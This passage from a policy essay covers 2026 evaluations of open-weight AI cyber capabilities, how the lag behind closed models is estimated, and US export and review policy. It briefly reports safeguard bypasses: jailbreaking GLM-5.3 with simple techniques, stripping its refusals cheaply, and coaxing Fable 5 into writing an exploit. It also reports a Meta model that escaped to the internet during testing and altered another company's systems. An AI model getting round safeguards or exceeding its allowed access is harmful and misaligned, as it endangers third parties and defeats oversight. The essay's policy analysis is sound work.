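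CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. On ExploitBench, a model tries to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

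In the newest assessment, published on 17 September 2026, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, cite that finding and add tests by their company, Anthropic, comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders since April because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main scores: GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56.

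Anthropic sells closed models and gains when open rivals look dangerous, so independent results matter. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for any open model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Both companies found GLM-5.3 strong, but it came close to Mythos Preview only in Anthropic's exploit tests.

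### Weak points in the method

CAISI's tests have some strengths. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it used non-public tasks that developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, compared with eight in CAISI's evaluation. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of translating software between programming languages.

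A more serious weakness is that CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place. CAISI acknowledged that users can remove these from any open-weight model, so its results are only a lower bound on the misuse to expect. The results also provide little evidence about what fine-tuning would add, including in Withers's case of a state with secret data. The comparison of jailbreaks is much more useful to a company choosing a chatbot than to an army.

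Some numbers are also less certain than they look. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment two weeks later gives it 24 percent. The difference is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench because its hosting arrangements limited the testing.

The findings on propaganda depend heavily on the language and the questions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and found that some Chinese models criticize the Chinese government. A small version of GLM-5.3 answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights,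 and named the United Nations among its sources.

### No thresholds and no military test

CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give scores and rankings but none of the risk thresholds that NTIA had called for. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, for example, but an official cannot tell from the report whether that is enough to justify a response. The government may have set thresholds elsewhere, perhaps in classified work.

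None of the four reports measures military usefulness either. The tasks cover cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and, for V4 Pro, abstract puzzles. NIST's summary of the first DeepSeek evaluation mentions no military task. The cyber tests come closest, since armed forces also attack networks, but neither they nor the mathematics tests would show whether a model can summarize intercepted messages accurately or draft a workable supply plan.

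CAISI also tested Chinese models, whereas the dispute over Llama was about what the PLA gains from American ones. CAISI already runs Chinese weights on its own servers, so it could compare Chinese and American models on military work. It would need realistic tasks for this, presumably from the Pentagon.

### How to calculate a lag

The simplest way to measure an open model's lag is to find the earliest closed model that performed as well and subtract the release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it performed like the closed GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so its overall lag was about six months.

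The difficult part is deciding which models are equally good. CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from everyone's answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. It gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has odds of success 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

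This allows comparisons between models that were not all given the same tests. But the formula gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well. CAISI partly avoids this problem by calculating a separate score for cyber tasks.

*How far behind are open models?* covers two further difficulties with measuring lags. One is that the first model to reach a given score may have been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so this luck tends to favor the closed side and make the lag look longer. The other is that a lag can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches, while the forward-looking lag is how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one. Published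 estimates are mostly backward-looking, because nobody can measure the forward-looking lag until the open model arrives. The policymaking runway is forward-looking, so officials have to assume that future lags will resemble recent ones.

### Current estimates and why they differ

The most detailed estimate for cybersecurity comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on attacks against simulated networks, including the 32-step attack later used to test Kimi K3. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed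 ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lag is probably larger on long tasks because, beyond individual skills, the model has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over many steps. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 had stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain the work. AISI also treated the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had few of them. The attacks faced no active defenders, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded network. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

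The choice of subject matters as well. CAISI reported these scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Translating software (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
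| School contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All three models score close to the maximum on the last two tests, so these tests can no longer distinguish between them. An average that includes many such tests will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on harder work.

Epoch AI put the average general lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. For cybersecurity, The Decoder reported an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly higher figure for GLM-5.3, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced in October. The most recent estimate is from 3 December 2026, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind.

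| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, Chinese against American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
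| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Scores of leading models | About 3 months |

The two estimates from May 2026 differ by a factor of two. CAISI compared Chinese models with US models, not open models with closed ones, and it relied more on private tests, where V4 Pro did worse. Because the groups use different tests, the rows of the table cannot be read as a trend. AISI's comparison with its own earlier results is better evidence that the gap in cyber capability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026.

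In a November report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The exploit tests of GLM-5.3 support this, since Anthropic published them only about five months after announcing Mythos Preview. On Barry's broader cyber measure, GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind. The committees' claim is well supported for building exploits but doubtful for cyber capability as a whole.

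### Which countries lead

China has the best open-weight models. In Raschka's comparison, the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind, nearly three months more. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want.

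The ranking was less clear a year earlier. In CAISI's December 2025 results, OpenAI's gpt-oss beat Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench, 49.5 percent to 40 percent, but scored lower on every test of software engineering, science and mathematics. Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its first month.

### A nine-month study and a shorter runway

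NTIA published its report nine months after President Biden signed his order. If a closed model showed a dangerous new cyber capability today and the president immediately ordered a study that took as long, the study would come out after an open model had the same capability. It would be two months late if open models lag closed ones by seven months, and five months late if they lag by four.

The study would only give advice, so the government would still have to write a rule and give companies time to comply. The January 2025 export rule gave them four months. Adding that to the nine months makes 13 months, even if officials draft the rule immediately, which is almost twice the longer runway and more than three times the shorter one.

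For example, a nine-month study begun when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 would finish in January 2027. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The study would have reached the president more than four months after that planned release.

A policy of waiting for evidence can therefore stop a release only if the evidence comes from closed models and officials act on it within a few months. But the average lag does not guarantee even four months. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made. By late September, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 had nearly repeated that jump in building exploits.

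### Faster procedures and limits prepared in advance

NTIA took nine months, but it was examining a whole field of policy for the first time and held a public consultation. A decision about one capability could be much quicker.

Testing has become quicker. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation more than eight months after the release of R1. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking came 36 days after that model's release, and its evaluation of GLM-5.2 took about a month (the report is dated 8 July but includes a share valuation from 17 July). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out seven days after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the weights were due. It was preliminary, but it shows that governments can get useful results before the weights are released.

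If officials had already agreed on the threshold, drafted the rule and secured the legal authority, a government could take one month to test a new closed model, one to confirm that it has crossed the threshold and one to give developers notice. A limit on open models with the same capability would then take effect after three months, which is less than AISI's shortest estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones.

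Thresholds written in advance can be set at the wrong level, though. If officials had decided in the spring of 2026 to act when an open model could complete AISI's 32-step attack, they would have had to decide in July whether one success in ten attempts counted. A low threshold would apply to models that mostly help defenders, and a high one might take effect only after attackers already had a useful tool. Officials could reduce this problem by reviewing the thresholds every few months, which is much less work than starting a new study.

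Developers can also delay a release themselves, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay was apparently too short, since Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200.

A faster American rule would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, which is a larger difficulty for Washington. As long as Chinese developers lead in open models, the first open model with a new capability will probably be Chinese.

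Defenders can use the time before advanced models become public, regardless of who publishes first. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software by giving them Mythos Preview before comparable models were public. Software companies still had to fix the flaws, but they could start without waiting for a federal study or a new export rule.

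## The exemption of American open models from the 2026 federal review

In June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to arrange early access to the most capable AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two closed-weight American models, saying that foreign military intelligence might use them. When the White House finished its review framework in August, it reportedly exempted American open-weight models. By then, officials and members of Congress were paying more attention to Chinese open models than to the Chinese military's use of American ones.

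### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave several agencies 60 days to:

- develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

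The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold. NTIA had asked for thresholds in 2024, and the order met that request only for cyber capabilities. The process is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

The order does not mention open weights. As written, it would cover any model above the threshold, whether or not the developer meant to publish the weights. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing AI models.

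Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

### The export-control directive of 12 June

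Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

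The directive was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials often use such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered all foreigners everywhere, which was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal powers his letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national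 security, and the other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use". The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar had raised this concern about Llama in 2024. The executive branch now acted on it within days, but against closed models. The published evidence for acting was thin. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

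If Anthropic is right, the reported technique adds no marginal risk under NTIA's test, because a Chinese intelligence unit could have got the same help from a model published in China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Officials may also have worried more about what a better bypass would unlock than about that one exploit, since the same underlying model powers Mythos 5.

In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told the House Foreign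 Affairs Committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick began to relax the controls on 26 June by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

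### What the August framework reportedly covers

On 4 August, administration officials described the finished framework to executives from leading AI companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about its contents only from reporters' unnamed sources.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described covered models as closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and expected the framework to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

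| Point | Published order (June) | Press accounts of the framework (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Any model above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed American models with state-of-the-art capabilities |
| Open weights | Not mentioned | Exempt; nothing in the framework restricts open models after release |
| Early access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review, with secure storage and logs of who uses the model |
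| Obligation | Voluntary, with no licensing | Voluntary, though executives think it risky to refuse |

The press accounts agree that there is an exemption but differ on its scope. Ramkumar reports that it covers open models from American companies, while Axios reports that the framework excludes open models in general. The difference matters little for Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to give their models to the US government anyway.

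It is less clear how the framework treats an American model whose developer plans to publish the weights but has not yet. Every open-weight model is closed until its release, and the clause Axios describes protects open models only "once they've been released". If officials go by a developer's intentions, a company could avoid the review by promising to publish.

The exemption may also be temporary. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still secret and its coverage uncertain in mid-October.

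### Why the White House may have exempted open models

Most explanations for the exemption are inferences by outsiders. Tech Brew suggested that the administration wanted more American open models after the recent alarm about Chinese ones. This fits the 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for leading American open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

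Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributed the exemption partly to lobbying. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) described a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy thought the campaign had "overshot its mark" by also sparing open models from safety review. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove that the lobbying caused the exemption.

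The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption, arguing that closed and open models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checkpoint would "create paperwork without producing equal protection". Closed and open models do differ in these ways. For example, a company that runs a closed model can keep working with the government after release, while a company that publishes weights has little left to offer once people have downloaded them.

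### Less scrutiny for models that nobody can recall

The main objection to the exemption is that a review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, yet only closed models reportedly get one. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on the day it received the government's letter and restored it with better safeguards 19 days later. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have achieved almost nothing, because the company could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded.

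MacCarthy used Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no sense in exempting it from testing for that reason.

Testing an open model can be useful even though users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. The June order calls for tests of what a model can do, and testers can measure that with the refusals already removed. The result would give defenders up to a month's warning even if the developer published the model anyway. MacCarthy gave a weaker answer to people who argue that such testing is pointless. He replied that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, but the operator of a closed model can at least notice and respond.

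The exemption probably does little harm at the moment. The best American open model is about six months behind the closed frontier, so few American open models, if any, would count as state of the art. For the same reason, including them would burden few developers. The gap in the framework would become serious if American companies met the Action Plan's goals and released open models at the frontier.

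*Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise in which developers could publish more capable models as they showed that doing so was safe. But neither that approach nor a wider federal review would by itself settle the dispute over military use. The government's benchmark measures hacking ability, so it would not show whether a model helps PLA officers plan operations or process intelligence.

Other critics objected to the framework's secrecy. Smaller AI companies complained that they did not know the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI in public view, not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

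### Distillation

A developer distills a strong model by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and training a second model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require access to the strong model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones, but leading American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

On 16 April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, described the forbidden kind of distillation to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In his testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), he said Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts with American companies, query their models on a huge scale and train on the results. According to OpenAI, these developers also use its models to filter training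 data and to rate a model's answers in place of people.

Mahmood cited Anthropic's count of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might look like an ordinary customer. MiniMax alone was responsible for over 13 million of them, so the total is much weaker evidence about other Chinese developers.

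Mahmood also argued that distillation may explain why the best Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. This inference is weak, because developers who read the same papers and work with fewer chips could also stay a few months behind. Mahmood acknowledged that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

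Distillation weakens the case for restricting American open weights, since anyone who can query a closed model can copy some of its abilities. But distillation takes time, money and many accounts, and the copy is usually imperfect, whereas published weights give a foreign laboratory the whole model at once.

### Congress turns to Chinese models

The April hearing was titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Moolenaar, who still chaired the committee, spoke first about chip smuggling, including a $2.5 billion case the Justice Department had announced in March (Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, questioned witnesses about distillation, among other things. The same day, the committee released *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report on Chinese efforts to acquire American AI.

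Other parts of the government took up distillation the following week. Helen Toner of CSET explained it to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April (CSET 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of export-control bills that included the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (House Select Committee on China), Moolenaar promised to keep working for laws that modernize export controls and limit China's access to American technology through distillation. He had wanted stronger protection for American AI since the Llama papers, but his main examples were now smuggled chips and copied closed models.

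On 29 April, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, announced a joint investigation of Chinese models, including open-weight ones. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes letters to two American companies, Anysphere and Airbnb. Anysphere had reportedly built its Composer 2 coding model on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Airbnb had said publicly that it used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because the model was "fast and cheap".

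The two chairmen worried that distilled models would lack the safeguards of the originals and so help hostile states, terrorists and criminals. They also feared that American business, government and defense contractors would come to depend on Chinese software. Moolenaar, who now objected to Americans building on Chinese open models, had also objected in 2024 when Chinese researchers built on an American one.

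The chairmen wrote that the Chinese share of "global AI workloads" had reportedly grown from one percent in late 2024 to an estimated 30 percent by the end of 2025. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives a similar figure from the firm's study with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In that study, however, Chinese open models reached 30 percent only in some weeks of 2025. If the chairmen's estimate comes from the study, they presented a temporary peak as a lasting share. OpenRouter's users may also differ from AI users in general.

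Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that the alleged misconduct was fraudulent API access and chip smuggling, not the publication of weights. This is right, and it suggests that the government should mainly police API accounts and chips. But the objection does not answer the chairmen's concern about dependence, which would remain even if Moonshot had trained its models honestly.

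The administration had several ways to restrict Chinese models. According to Axios, it had considered letting American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had also weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that Americans need a licence to deal with. In August, Axios described the question as far from resolved.

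### Who opposes restrictions

Companies responded to the debate with an open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 250 companies and organizations signed it, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, but Anthropic is not on the list.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued against a ban, mainly because open models lower costs and increase competition, outside researchers can find their flaws, and defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also wanted it to use targeted laws against unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general.

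The argument about defenders is the most relevant to national security. A hospital that is not among a closed developer's chosen partners may have no way to get a model with strong cyber skills except through open weights. But attackers would get the same weights, and the signatories gave no evidence about which side gains more. They did not mention China or foreign armed forces.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommended. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, Hugging Face hosts the files, and companies like DoorDash and Uber may want cheaper AI. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, so their support is less obviously self-interested, though both have also published open weights. However, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, had argued earlier that month that open models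 discourage investment in frontier AI, according to Truth on the Market.

The industry was still campaigning on December 2, when Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported an appeal by the Business Software Alliance that emphasized lower costs across many industries. That is a good economic reason to keep open models available, but it does not help to estimate what a rival military gains from them.

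### How a ban might work

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to be able to outlaw individual models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Banning such a model would leave it on the dark web, where ordinary companies would not use it. He compares such a ban to those on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some criminals evade them.

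This would probably work against casual users but not against the PLA, which does not depend on American hosts. MacCarthy acknowledges that the main difficulty lies outside American jurisdiction and proposes cooperating with China on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That might help with criminals and terrorists, but not with Chinese military use, because Washington would need the cooperation of the government whose army uses the model.

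Officials would have to act before publication to keep weights from a foreign army, as Khawam argues in discussing chokepoints. The June directive suggests a way to do this. The Commerce Department could send a developer an "is informed" letter about unpublished weights. In one respect, this letter would have a stronger legal basis than the one to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review doubts that letting a foreigner query a model counts as exporting it, since the user never sees the weights, but says access to the weights probably is a release of technology. The department would still have to explain why it was preventing a publication that export law does not normally restrict.

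### The First Amendment

A rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely accept. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If courts treated model weights as speech, the government would probably have to show that publishing a particular model threatened serious and immediate harm. NTIA's finding that the marginal risk to military research was "unknown" would fall far short of that standard.

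It remains unclear whether weights are speech, since people rarely read them. The argument for protecting them is that they are information, which researchers publish to share what they have learned. A court might protect the accompanying code and research paper but not the weights.

Even if a licensing law were constitutional in principle, it would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. The June directive is a poor model in this respect. Anthropic received a private letter with no details of the security concern, and the members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had to ask what criteria he would use to lift the restriction.

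Harvard Law Review points out that free-speech principles also appear in sanctions law, which bars the president from controlling "informational materials". On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech made this argument in a lawsuit against the directive. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether a model counts as information.

### Whether officials have reassessed foreign military use

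The June 2026 order contains no new assessment of what foreign armed forces gain from American open models. Lutnick's letter relied on a military-intelligence risk, but the letter concerned two closed models. CAISI's public evaluations this year tested Chinese models, and the House investigation concerned Americans' use of those models.

The White House's National Security Science and Technology Strategy, dated August 2026, would have been a natural place for such an assessment. It names AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for battlefield dominance and lists 12 subfields. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the strategy's 24 pages mention neither open weights nor open-source software.

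The government may have studied the question in secret, since both the cyber benchmark and the review framework are unpublished. Officials considering whether to extend the framework to open models would have good reason to study it. Stan reports that the White House science office still has to produce a separate AI plan, which could address open weights.
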